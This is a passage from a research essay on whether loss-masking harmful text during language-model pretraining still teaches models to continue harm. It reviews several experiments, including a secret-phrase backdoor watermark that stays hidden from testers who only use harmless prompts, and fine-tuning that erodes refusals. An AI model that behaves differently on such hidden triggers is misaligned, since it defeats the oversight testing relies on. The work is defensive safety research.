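With perfect recall on follow-on text, none of what remains is harmful, however persistent the harm was. Even if 99 in 100 harmful sentences lead to another, the model trains only on the hundredth case, in which somebody objects or changes the subject or the text moves on. This gives it direct practice in leaving the harmful theme. Wang and colleagues have this case in mind when they describe the objective as encouraging low-risk text after high-risk text. It is also the best argument for masking over deletion, because a model that never reads harmful passages gets no practice in turning away from them.

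Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented authors comes close to this case, since the researchers could label every name exactly. They trained a small model on answers about the authors with the names masked, then asked it questions that contained the names. The masked model repeated a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 57.5% for the original model and 34.3% for a model trained without a mask, although no part of the loss had penalised the names. It wrote "she" or "he", or worded the answer to avoid the name. The formula suggests an explanation. An answer can open with a name or with some other word, so if training makes the other words more likely, it must make the names less likely.

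That explanation applies only when some unmasked text can follow the context. When the mask covers every possible continuation, $Z(c)$ is zero and the loss doesn't constrain what the model writes there. This happens in the middle of a harmful sentence once every possible ending would also be masked, and in a manual when every remaining step is flagged, down to the end of the document. As Yuan and colleagues point out, a mask removes a target without supplying another. The model then relies on what it learned elsewhere, for example that step four of a recipe follows step three.

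Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, created empty contexts of this kind on purpose, to keep models from reciting their training data. Their mask depends only on the tokens before a position, so it covers whichever token follows a selected context. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 2,000 Wikipedia passages, 50 times each, with about a quarter of the tokens masked. In the model's attempts to reproduce the passages, the first wrong token was a masked one 81.4% of the time, so the mask did keep the model from learning what to predict at those points.

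Hans and colleagues count a wrong guess at a masked token as a success, because the model then fails to copy the text exactly. In an illustrative calculation, they suppose that a model guesses each masked token correctly with probability 0.95, simply from its general knowledge of the language. Masking a third of the tokens then cuts the chance of an exact 256-token copy from 77% to 1%. Wrong guesses are much less reassuring when the text is harmful, because a model that replaces a few words in a set of harmful instructions may still have written harmful instructions.

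A mask that catches a harmful passage only some of the time is also dangerous. If only one continuation ever follows a context, $p(x \mid c)$ is 1, and the formula gives $q(x \mid c) = 1 $ for any mask that misses it even occasionally, because nothing else in the loss competes with it. Hans and colleagues warn that if the mask falls on different tokens each time a passage appears, the model eventually learns the whole passage. *Apertus* reports this problem at scale. Its mask, of the same kind, depended on the 50 preceding tokens, so a one-token difference between a web copy of a book and another copy was enough to change it. The web copy revealed what the mask had hidden in the other, and the model could memorise the entire sequence. A much-copied set of harmful instructions could leak in the same way if the classifier catches some copies and misses others.

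The assumption of ample data is harder to meet in contexts where the mask removes almost all of the follow-on text. If harm continues 99% of the time and the mask's recall is 0.99, only about 2 in 100 follow-on sentences stay unmasked, and half of those are harmful. Hans and colleagues found that their masked models lagged behind ordinary ones that had read the same amount of text, but reached a similar loss on new text once both had trained on the same number of unmasked tokens. By that measure, the model would need roughly 50 times as much text to learn what to do in such a context as it would without the mask.

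### Auditing the follow-on text

A developer doesn't need to know $h$, $r$ or $f$ to find out what a mask is teaching. The harmful share of the unmasked sentences that follow harmful ones is

$$\frac{h(1-r)}{h(1-r)+(1-h)(1-f)},$$

which is the continuation rate at the optimum. So it is enough to draw a random sample of unmasked sentences that come directly after masked ones, have people label them, and count. This can happen before any training. In the example, about 29 in 100 would turn out to be harmful.

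The sample has to come from this text. Checking the masked sentences shows how many of them should have been masked, but not what the classifier missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects items from a collection. Even if every unselected item were relevant, the labels inside the selection would be the same. Sampling from all unmasked text would be valid but misleading. In the example, only about 0.5% of that text is harmful, because most of the corpus is nowhere near a harmful passage.

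Lawyers have long used the same kind of audit when they search large collections of documents for evidence. They call the share of relevant documents among those nobody reviewed "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the usual sample size as 2,399, which puts the estimate within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Far fewer labels would distinguish 4% from 29%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an exact upper limit on the true share when none of $n$ labelled sentences is harmful. The limit is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. With 300 such sentences and a risk of 5%, it is 1%.

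Labellers need to see the masked sentence too, since "Good tip" is harmful only after certain tips. They should also check that the masked sentence is itself harmful. Harmless sentences are 20 times as common in the example, so with a false-positive rate of 1% they would make up 18% of everything masked, and the text after them would dilute the estimate.

It is tempting to have a language model do the labelling. That requires a correction for the model's own errors, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out. If the judge flags a share $u$ of the sample, catches a share $s_e$ of the harmful sentences and passes a share $s_p$ of the harmless ones, the estimate of the true share is

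$$\frac{u+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}.$$

In the study by Yue and Vance, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 69% of toxic replies to toxic comments. A judge that caught harmful replies at the same rate and passed 95% of harmless ones would flag 23.3% of the sample in the example, and the correction would bring this back to 29%.

Correcting for a judge's errors does not give a useful estimate if the judge catches very little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined language models that check the work of automated transaction agents, where the judge's recall was about 0.2. The paper estimates that if such a judge reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, and that a reported rate near zero is uninformative. Follow-on text is especially hard to judge because one classifier has already missed every harmful sentence in the sample. A judge that tends to miss the same kinds of sentences will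 do worse on this text than on harmful text in general, so its recall has to be measured on unmasked follow-on sentences that people have labelled.

The overall figure can also hide the worst material. Each source adds to the sample in proportion to how many of its follow-on sentences the mask keeps, so a set of manuals with nearly every step masked adds little, even if all the surviving steps are harmful. Separate samples for insults, instructions and other kinds of harm would reveal such cases.

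If the results are bad, the developer will want to use the labelled sentences to improve the classifier. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow this, but the same labels can't then be used to test the new version, so the developer needs a fresh sample.

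## Do models learn from the tokens that follow a masked passage?

The odds rule assumes that a model learns to predict the text after a masked span, using the span as context. Experiments with secret phrases, authors' names, maths errors and medical text all indicate that models do this. None of this material is harmful, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how often a model trained with masking would continue an insult or dangerous instructions.

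### A secret phrase that still works

The simplest test is Kosireddy and Lucas's second experiment, which they ran alongside the one with the email signature. A model's owner can prove that a copy is theirs with a backdoor watermark, which means training the model to give a recognisable response to a secret phrase. Kosireddy and Lucas inserted the words "milk represent particular" at a random point between the first and last lines of each of 100 company emails. At the end of each email, they added a sentence announcing that it had been modified for research. They then trained one small GPT-2 model on the emails with the ordinary loss and another with the three-word phrase masked from the loss. Both losses included the announcement.

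After three passes through the data, the masked model never wrote the phrase in 100 samples from a blank prompt, while the unmasked model wrote it in 6. But when the prompt contained the phrase, the masked model produced the announcement in 89 of 100 samples, compared with 75 for the unmasked model. After one pass, the masked model did so in 33 samples and the unmasked model in 14. If the phrase were harmful text and the announcement its continuation, the masked model would almost never start the harmful text itself but would often continue it when the prompt contained it.

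Kosireddy and Lucas don't report how often the announcement appeared without the phrase in the prompt. In the signature experiment, the unmasked model often wrote the signature from a blank prompt, so the phrase may not account for all of the 89%. It is also unclear why the masked model did better. Kosireddy and Lucas suspect their training settings or the small samples, and they trained only one model of each kind.

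They wanted the phrase to stay secret from anyone who samples large amounts of text from the model and looks for odd wording. For a watermark, this is an advantage. With harmful text it would be a problem, because tests with harmless prompts could find nothing wrong with a model that readily continues harm once a user supplies some. (Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, build a safety method on the same effect, with a special token in place of the phrase.)

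### Facts tied to a masked name

A fixed phrase followed by a fixed sentence is about as easy as such learning gets. The experiment with invented authors by Wang and colleagues, whose masked model seldom wrote the names, used more varied text and also tested what the model had learned about each author. The dataset, TOFU, consists of questions and answers, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on the answers alone. One answer begins "Roshni Rahman is best known for her work in the genre of Chick Lit". The mask covers the name, but the loss still contains the term

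$$-\log p_\theta(\text{Chick} \mid \text{Roshni Rahman is best known for her work in the genre of}).$$

In this sentence, only the masked name identifies the author. If the model later answers a question about Rahman's genre correctly, it has either connected the genre with the name or guessed.

GPT-4o then judged the models' answers to the questions. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

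| Training on the answers | Fully correct | Some correct information | Answers containing a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 15.5% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 28.2% | 51.4% | 34.3% |
| Names masked | 20.8% | 44.0% | 4.1% |
| Names under unlikelihood loss | 22.3% | 43.6% | 1.5% |

Masked training increased the number of fully correct answers by 70% as much as ordinary training did. The untrained model's answers also contain many names, but only because it copies them from the questions. When asked what Rahman is best known for, the untrained model described an Indian actress, model and producer, while a masked model answered with books in the Chick Lit genre. For another author, a masked model correctly recalled that critics praised "meticulous research" and a "unique perspective", but made the same mistake on the third item as a model trained without a mask.

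Ordinary training gave the most correct answers, which Wang and colleagues find unsurprising because it trains on the full text of the answers. The masked models may also do worse because they avoid the name. In training, most facts came after the name in the same answer, so a model that repeats the name recreates that context, while one that opens with "She" has to rely on the name in the question. Word order can also interfere with learning, in ordinary training as well as masked training. One training answer starts "Having been brought up by a counselor and a professor" and only then gives the author's name, so the model predicts the parents' professions before it has read whose parents they are.

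The gain may not come entirely from linking facts to names. Training on the answers also teaches a model what TOFU answers tend to look like, which should help it guess. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model with the names deleted, which would have shown how much this contributes. They also used GPT-4o as the judge but compared its verdicts with their own on only 15 answers.

Still, the result is hard to explain unless the models learned a good deal from the text after the masked names. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to learn the facts here. If the masked text instead described the start of a permit fraud and the unmasked text described the next step, the loss would have the same form, but the same kind of learning would be a failure. The test also resembles a user pasting harmful text into a prompt, because each question contains the masked name.

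Wang and colleagues' experiment was on a very different scale, however. They fine-tuned on TOFU alone, for three passes, because they expected a few hundred examples to have a negligible effect among billions of tokens of pretraining text. One unmasked step from one set of instructions would probably have as little effect. The concern is patterns that repeatedly follow masked spans, such as joining in with an insult.

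### When a correction always follows

The same kind of learning can be useful. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wanted models to correct their own mistakes during a calculation, so they put mistakes into the training text, each followed by a correction. They worried that the model would learn to make the mistakes, but wondered whether masking them would leave it with nothing to learn beyond the correct steps.

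Ye and colleagues used computer-generated word problems in which each step of the solution defines one quantity in terms of others. Each mistake was a step that began to define a quantity that could not yet be worked out. A special token meaning "go back" followed, and then another attempt. With a retry rate of 0.5, each attempt at a step had an even chance of being a mistake. They trained models from scratch on the same number of tokens at each retry rate, with and without a loss mask on the wrong attempts, and averaged accuracy over a range of tests.

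| Retry rate | Accuracy without a mask | Accuracy with mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 91.8% | not applicable |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

In the right-hand column, at a retry rate of 0.5, the masked model did almost six points better than the model trained on error-free data. It did so with no training in writing the mistakes, and it saw fewer problems because the mistakes took up space in its data. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. The most natural explanation is that the model learned from reading mistakes and predicting what came after them.

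The experiment is better known for the conclusion that masking the mistakes is unnecessary, which comes from comparing the two columns. The wrong attempts were random and varied, so even a model trained on them without a mask usually assigned a higher probability to a correct step than to any particular mistake. At a retry rate of 0.2, such a model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 0.5, it went back two to four times, and masking lowered that number. Masking therefore reduced how often the model started on a mistake, but accuracy hardly changed because the model had also learned to recover.

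The model learned to go back after a mistake because the token for going back followed every wrong attempt in the training text, whether or not the attempt itself was masked. If the solutions had continued from the wrong step, as pupils' solutions often do, the masked model would presumably have learned to continue too. Harmful text online is often more like those solutions than like the ones Ye and colleagues trained on. Open disagreement was rare, for example, in the offensive Reddit threads that Baheti and colleagues studied. Another reason the finding that masking is unnecessary shouldn't carry over to harmful text is that common insults recur in much the same words, so a model trained on them without a mask can learn to start them.

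Ye and colleagues also tried to teach the correction habit to a model already pretrained on error-free solutions. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Even with plenty of examples, accuracy did not improve significantly. Full fine-tuning worked, but it took at least as much compute as including the mistakes in pretraining. Objecting to an insult or changing the subject is surely easier than repairing a calculation, so those habits may take less training to add later.

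### Wrong words that the model only reads

In the maths data, the text after a mistake deliberately responded to it, whereas Yuan and colleagues studied wrong words that the following text ignores. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens in ordinary web text. They chose some replacements at random and used a small language model to choose others that fitted the text before them but were still wrong. They used the two copies of each document described earlier, one for the model to read and one to supply the tokens to predict, so they could put the same errors into either copy or both. They then measured how much worse the trained model was at predicting clean text, and called this the damage.

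Plausible errors did more damage when the model only read them than when it only learned to predict them. For GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, this held in 95% of 19,531 stretches of held-out text. Random errors almost always did more damage when the model only learned to predict them. The same contrast appeared in two other model families, at different sizes, training lengths and error rates. A token can therefore affect a model considerably even if the model never learns to predict it.

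Yuan and colleagues then tested a loss mask on the plausible errors. They knew exactly which tokens were wrong, a level of accuracy no real classifier could match. They measured the share of the damage from ordinary training on all the errors that the mask undid. This share was −13% for GPT-2 and −0.3% for SmolLM2, a more recent small model, so masking made GPT-2 slightly worse and left SmolLM2 almost unchanged.

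Part of the reason may be that a mask discards the target along with the error. Masking removed about a tenth of what the models had to learn from, and this loss could have cancelled out a real benefit. The runs in which the model only read the errors are better evidence that the damage came through the context, because the model still had the correct word to predict at every position. When Yuan and colleagues instead used the labels to mark the unreliable tokens in the input, this undid about 40% of the damage.

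Masking harmful text can still be useful despite these percentages, which measure how well a model predicts clean text, whereas a developer masks an insult to stop the model from writing it. The wrong words also had no connection with what followed, while a harmful passage often does. When Yuan and colleagues varied this connection in a further experiment, making the replacement word more plausible after the preceding text increased the damage from reading it if the later text didn't suit the word, but slightly reduced the damage if it did. What a model learns from a token it only reads thus depends on what comes next. It may learn from a wrong word that the context is a poor guide, but if a harmful passage usually leads to more harm, the model can correctly learn that connection.

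Yuan and colleagues replaced 32-token stretches of human text with fluent text from a language model, then resumed the original. A pretrained model's loss on the first human token after the replacement rose by 8.7 to 9.6, depending on how the text was generated, compared with 6.4 after random tokens. A model evidently predicts what comes next more confidently after fluent text than after gibberish. Harmful passages on the web are mostly fluent, so a model probably relies on them heavily when it predicts the text that follows.

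The damage appeared in test text that contained no wrong words, so whatever the models learned after reading errors must have changed their predictions in places with no errors nearby. Real models therefore departed from the odds rule, which treats every context separately. If the same happens with harmful text, some of what a model learns after masked insults could affect how it replies to polite questions.

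### Reading medicine without learning to write it

Rathi and Radford's experiment is closer to masking a theme than any of these, because they used a classifier to mask an entire subject. They also directly compared loss masking with token removal, which keeps the model from reading the flagged tokens as well as from learning to predict them.

To find out how much medical knowledge each model really lacked, they fine-tuned it on medical articles and counted the tokens it needed to predict such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. For each model, they used the learning rate that required the fewest tokens. For comparison, they included RMU, a method that makes a trained model forget a subject by scrambling its internal representations of that subject. The table gives the results for models with 1.8 billion parameters, relative to RMU.

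| Treatment | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Deleting whole documents | 1.5 |
| Loss mask on medical tokens | 3 |
| Removal of medical tokens | 13 |

The masked model needed less than a quarter as much text as the model that never had the tokens in its input. It had evidently learned something from having them there, even though the loss never trained it to produce them. Masking was still twice as durable as deleting whole documents.

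The gap between 3 and 13 combines several effects, so it doesn't measure only the medicine learned through context. The classifier misses some medical tokens, which then get the ordinary loss under either treatment. The masked model predicts these tokens after readable medical text, while the other model often predicts them after placeholders. The part of the gap due to these missed tokens corresponds closely to a model learning from harmful sentences that a classifier misses after a masked passage.

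Another part probably comes from the masked model's representations of medical words. Gradients from later tokens train its lower layers on those words, which gives it a head start when it is later trained to write about medicine. This can speed up relearning without making the model any more likely to continue medical text beforehand. Performance before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to relearning speed. The RMU model was much worse at medical text than the others before fine-tuning, yet it caught up first. Removal may also have made relearning artificially slow, because a model trained on placeholders in place of medical words has to learn to read those words.

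The models' refusals support the same conclusion. Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model with tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The masked model refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn when the model only has to tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. If so, the masked model had become too familiar with medical words to learn refusal this way.

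None of these tests compared how often the masked model and the model that had the tokens removed continue a medical passage. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models, when asked health questions, would produce medical words after reading some, but almost always misused them. One explained that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. This is reassuring for dangerous knowledge, since garbled instructions are less useful than correct ones, but much less so for insults, which don't have to be accurate.

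### Why a signature is easier to suppress than a theme

Kosireddy and Lucas's experiment with an email signature remains the clearest success for loss masking. Even after a single pass through the emails, a model trained without masking completed the signature in 86% of samples when given its opening, while a model trained with the signature masked never did. Most of the conditions that made this success possible are missing when the masked text is an insult or a set of instructions.

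A program can find a known signature with a plain text search, so the mask caught every copy. The signature also came at the end of the email, with no text after it to continue it, so in terms of the odds rule, no part of it remained in the loss. Harmful themes, by contrast, come in many different wordings, many of which a classifier will miss, and they tend to continue into the next sentence.

The phone number in the signature was made up, so the model can't work it out from other training data. If the mask hides the number everywhere it appears, the model can't learn it, and whatever it writes instead is harmless. But a model that has never trained on a particular guide to faking a permit may still know from other pages how official stamps look and what a laminator does. If it reads the opening of the guide, it can use that knowledge to write its own continuation.

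Kosireddy and Lucas also used a different standard of success, counting only exact copies of the signature. That is a reasonable test for a phone number, because one wrong digit makes it useless, but harmful text is usually still harmful after such small changes.

Even with private strings, a model may have learned about text it doesn't write. Kosireddy and Lucas presented a follow-up paper, *Loss Masking Under the Hood*, at the Seventh Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing (PrivateNLP) in July 2026. *Loss Masking Under the Hood* found that the model's hidden states still encode the masked identity, according to Yuan and colleagues. That may be acceptable for a phone number, as long as the model never prints it. But with a harmful theme, the model can use the same kind of internal information to predict the text that follows, and the ordinary loss on that text trains it to do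 so.

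## Have masked models been shown to continue harmful text?

As of early December 2026, no known experiment measures how often a masked model continues harmful text, compared with a similar model that never read the masked passages. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on toxic Reddit posts, and the masked models wrote less toxic text than models trained on the same posts without a mask. But they averaged the toxicity scores over harmless and toxic prompts together, and that average can stay level even if a model continues harmful text more often.

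### Five treatments of the same Reddit posts

The experiment started from OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers had published a nearly finished copy along with the training text, so Wang and colleagues could rerun the last 4 billion tokens of training with some documents swapped for Reddit posts. The posts were from 2023 and had failed the toxicity filter that Dolma, OLMo's training text, had passed.

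The span classifier gave 97 million of the Reddit tokens a toxicity score below 0.0001, 34 million a score above 0.99 and 81 million a score in between. The five versions of the model differ in how their training handled these three groups. The last column of the table gives each version's perplexity on unseen, harmless Reddit posts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 17 matches the uncertainty of a choice among 17 equally likely tokens.

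| Version | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk Baseline | ordinary loss | absent | absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic Baseline | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | ordinary loss | loss mask | loss mask | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

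The control is OLMo 1B as its developers finished it. Wang and colleagues trained each of the other versions three times, with a different data order and selection of Reddit posts each time.

To measure toxic output, they gave each model 2,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a standard test built from sentences on the web. The models continued the prompts by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and Perspective scored the continuations. To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the model's last hidden states as input, on 8,000 labelled comments and tested it on 2,000 others.

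Wang and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, but they describe how the versions ranked. The Toxic Baseline wrote significantly more toxic text than any other version. The control wrote the least, but was also the worst at recognising toxic comments. Both SLUNG versions recognised them better than the Toxic Baseline. After further training on 150,000 instructions and answers, the SLUNG versions still best combined good recognition with low toxicity.

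Masked SLUNG and the Low-risk Baseline both had the ordinary loss on the 97 million harmless tokens and on nothing else from Reddit, but only Masked SLUNG also had the toxic sentences in its input. It became better at recognising toxic comments, while the Low-risk Baseline did not improve. Masked SLUNG almost certainly learned this by predicting the text after the toxic sentences, since the loss gave it no other way to learn from them. The masked text was itself harmful, unlike in the experiments with authors' names and medical text, but the test measured whether the model could recognise toxic comments, which is a different skill from continuing them.

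The treatments don't seem to have damaged the models in general, since all four trained versions had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83 on unseen Dolma documents. But Unlikelihood SLUNG did worse than the other three on harmless Reddit posts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from anything that resembles Reddit, so some of its low toxicity may come from writing less like a Reddit user altogether.

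### A very wide mask

Masked SLUNG's mask covered more than half of the Reddit text, leaving a sentence unmasked only if the classifier rated it almost certainly harmless. Few openly toxic sentences can have been left unmasked, so the text after masked passages was probably much cleaner than it would be under a narrower mask. In terms of the odds rule, recall was high but there were many false positives. The low toxicity of this version is therefore weak evidence about a mask that covers only the worst sentences, which a developer might prefer because it wastes less text.

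None of the five versions tests a narrow mask. Unlikelihood SLUNG comes closest, because it kept the ordinary loss on the 81 million possibly toxic tokens, including any that followed a definitely toxic sentence. But it also penalised the definitely toxic tokens, and that penalty may have cancelled out whatever the model learned from the possibly toxic ones. A version that masked only the 34 million definitely toxic tokens would have shown how much the width of the mask matters.

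Even a very wide mask can miss polite agreement with harmful text. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers rely too much on swearwords and slurs, so Perspective would probably miss such agreement in a model's output too.

### Why an average over prompts is not enough

The Low-risk Baseline is close to the control that a direct test needs. In the thread about the bicycle chain, it would train on "Is my chain worn? Clowns should walk.", with the insult in the middle cut out. Masked SLUNG would train on the same two posts with the insult still in view. Suppose that both models learn from the third post, which the classifier missed. The Low-risk Baseline learns to be rude after a polite question, and the masked model learns to be rude after an insult. The first kind of learning raises the start rate and the second raises the continuation rate. (Cutting sentences out also brings together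 posts that don't answer each other, which is why the control is only close to the right one.)

A single average could easily come out the same for both models. Of the prompts that Gehman and colleagues collected, 21,744 are toxic and 77,272 are not. If Wang and colleagues drew their 2,000 at random, about 440 were toxic, or 22%. With $s$ for the start rate and $k$ for the continuation rate, the share of toxic outputs over all prompts is about

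$$0.78\,s + 0.22\,k.$$

A model can become about a third more likely to continue toxic text while the average stays the same, if it also starts toxic text less often. For example, suppose one model starts toxic text in 5% of cases and continues it in 20%, while another starts it in 3% and continues it in 27%. Both produce toxic output for 8.3% of the prompts. A large effect would be harder to miss, because a rise of 30 percentage points in the continuation rate alone would add 6.6 points to the average. Wang and colleagues averaged Perspective scores instead of counting toxic outputs, but the weighting works the same way.

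Splitting the scores by prompt would help, but most of the toxic prompts in this test stop before the point where a masked passage would end. Gehman and colleagues made their prompts by cutting sentences in half, so a typical prompt is about 12 tokens long and stops mid-sentence. The SLUNG mask covered whole sentences, so when the first half of a training sentence was toxic, the mask would usually have covered the second half too, even if that half was harmless. The masked model therefore had little direct training on how to finish a toxic sentence. Its training on follow-on text began at the next sentence. A user who pastes in a complete insult puts the model at that point, but a prompt that stops halfway through an insult does not, at least until the model has finished the sentence.

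Greedy decoding adds another difficulty because both rates are probabilities, and greedy decoding shows only the most probable token at each step. Suppose a model has two possible replies to an insult, each beginning with a different word. If the probability of the harmful reply rises from 0.1 to 0.4, greedy decoding still produces the harmless one every time. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the measured rate jumps from zero to 100%.

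### More toxic posts, more toxic output

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of toxic Reddit text, from 20 million to 320 million tokens. To save compute, they trained each version once, on 1 billion tokens in total. As the amount of toxic text grew, both the Toxic Baseline and Masked SLUNG became better at recognising toxicity and wrote more toxic text. The rise in toxic output was much smaller for Masked SLUNG, but it occurred even though the model's loss excluded every sentence that the classifier had scored above 0.0001.

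Training on unmasked toxic data can make a model's output much more toxic. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts, the average toxicity of models' output on 3,000 prompts of the same kind rose from 31 to 46 out of 100 when 4chan made up a tenth of the training data. Those models were trained from scratch and on different text, so the figures can't be compared directly with the SLUNG ones, but they make it plausible that masking removed most of an otherwise large effect.

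The model may have learned to continue toxic text by training on the sentences after masked ones, which would explain the remaining rise under the mask. The rise could also have other causes, including chance, because we can tell little from a single run about how much results vary between runs. Even with three runs, in the experiment with invented authors, the share of answers containing a name after ordinary training was uncertain by 9.2 points either way.

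Another possible explanation is that the models were simply becoming more like Reddit. At the largest amount tested, Reddit posts made up about a third of the training text, compared with 5% in the main experiment, and even harmless Reddit posts are blunter than most of Dolma. Toxic sentences that the classifier missed could also have raised the start rate, wherever they appeared in a thread.

Training the Low-risk Baseline on the sentences classified as harmless in each amount of Reddit text would control for both of these causes, because it and Masked SLUNG would have the ordinary loss on the same sentences, including the toxic ones that the classifier missed. If the masked model's toxicity rose faster than the baseline's, and mainly on toxic prompts, learning from follow-on text would be the most likely explanation. Wang and colleagues discuss this run only for the Toxic Baseline and the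 two SLUNG versions, and only for all prompts together, so the rise is consistent with this mechanism but could also have other causes.

### Masking the first five tokens of an answer

In fine-tuning, researchers have masked the opening of harmful answers and left the rest in the loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, studied what happens when a customer adapts a chatbot to a dataset that includes harmful material. They fine-tuned Llama models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests on 90,000 ordinary instruction-answer pairs and 22,000 harmful ones.

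To find where the damage showed, they compared the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of two others, token by token. One was the original, safe model. The other was a model that they had deliberately trained on harmful answers. They measured the distance between two sets of predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, which is zero when the two are identical, and computed

$$\Delta = D_{\text{safe}} - D_{\text{harmful}}.$$

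A high value means the fine-tuned model has moved away from the safe model and towards the harmful one. The values were largest in the first few tokens of the answer, where affirmative openings had replaced refusals such as "I cannot assist you."

Li, Liu and colleagues then masked the first five tokens of every answer. This made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but they call the gain minor. The model also became worse at ordinary tasks, because a harmless answer often gets to the point in its first few words. Tokens later in the answer also had high values of $\Delta$. Some, like "crime", are clearly related to harm, but others look innocuous.

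The gain was small, even though masking the first five tokens of every answer meant that nothing in the fine-tuning data directly trained the model on how to begin. If the model had treated each position separately, it would have kept opening with refusals. The later tokens must therefore have changed its behaviour, either by weakening its refusals through the shared parameters or by training it to continue a harmful answer after almost any opening. The harmful answers may not be the whole cause, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. A high $\Delta$ at a given token shows only that the model's predictions changed there, not that training on that token changed them.

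To choose better tokens to mask, Li, Liu and colleagues developed a method called TOSS. It uses two reference models, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and one on useful ones. A token $y_j$ in the answer to an instruction $x$ gets the score

$$S(y_j) = \log p_{\text{harmful}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log p_{\text{useful}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

For example, if the harmful model gives a token probability 0.5 and the useful model gives it 0.1, the score is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. TOSS masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. Unlike the sentence classifier in the SLUNG experiment, TOSS considers the request and the answer so far, so it could flag "Laminate it" in a guide to forging permits. In one harmful answer about opening an employer's safe, TOSS discarded the words "breaking safe" and ordinary words later in the answer.

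A second version, TOSS-Pro, retrains the harmful reference model on the examples with the highest-scoring tokens and then scores everything again. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns of figures are win rates, or how often GPT-4o preferred the model's response to that of a model with ordinary fine-tuning. The last column is the share of harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test that the model did not refuse. SEAL is an earlier method that drops whole examples.

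| Fine-tuning method | Safety (Anthropic test) | Safety (HEx-PHI) | Ordinary tasks | Not refused (HEx-PHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 50% | 50% | 87% |
| A random tenth of tokens dropped | 53% | 65% | 48% | 83% |
| SEAL | 58% | 69% | 57% | 74% |
| TOSS | 89% | 88% | 68% | 55% |
| TOSS-Pro | 89% | 94% | 69% | 44% |

Masking tokens throughout the answer thus worked far better than dropping whole examples. But the win rates make the method look better than it is, because they compare it with a very unsafe model. In the last column, the TOSS model still failed to refuse more than half of the harmful instructions. That column probably overstates the danger, because Li, Liu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which can miss refusals like the TOSS model's "Oh no, little one! It's not a good idea". On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the TOSS model's responses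 averaged 2.7, compared with 4.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

TOSS also depends on the quality of its harmful reference model. When Llama-2 was the model being protected, its win rate on HEx-PHI was about 70% with a reference trained on 1,300 harmful examples, but 44% with one trained on 500, which is worse than with no masking. TOSS-Pro raised both win rates to 74%.

These results don't apply directly to pretraining. The Llama models could already refuse, so the first few tokens determined whether they refused or gave a harmful answer, but a model in pretraining hasn't yet learned to refuse. Fine-tuning also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, on data in which about a fifth of the examples were harmful, whereas harmful passages are a small part of a huge and varied pretraining corpus. Finally, every safety test began with a harmful request and let the model start its own answer.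 To test whether the model had learned to continue harmful text, Li, Liu and colleagues would have had to supply the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

### Designing a direct test

Two other experiments from 2026 have some of the features needed to answer this question. Rathi and Radford compared nearly all the necessary versions of a model, but they used medical text and did not separate the start rate from the continuation rate. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* compares two 120-billion-parameter models that differ only in whether training masked the loss on the quarantine marker. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the masked model behaved much more safely, for reasons the paper calls poorly understood. But the mask covered the marker, not the harmful text.

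A direct test on toxic text would need at least four versions of the same model: one with no mask, one with a loss mask, one with token removal and one trained only on the harmless sentences. The last three would have the ordinary loss on the same tokens, but before those tokens the loss-masked model would read the harmful passage, the token-removal model would read placeholders, and the fourth model would read neither.

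Training two versions without the harmful text is worthwhile because each has its own flaw. The one trained on placeholders is not exposed to real insults until the test, and the other is trained on threads with gaps. If the masked model continues toxic text more often than both, neither flaw is a likely explanation. A fifth version, with only the definitely toxic sentences masked, would show whether the continuation rate rises when the mask covers less text.

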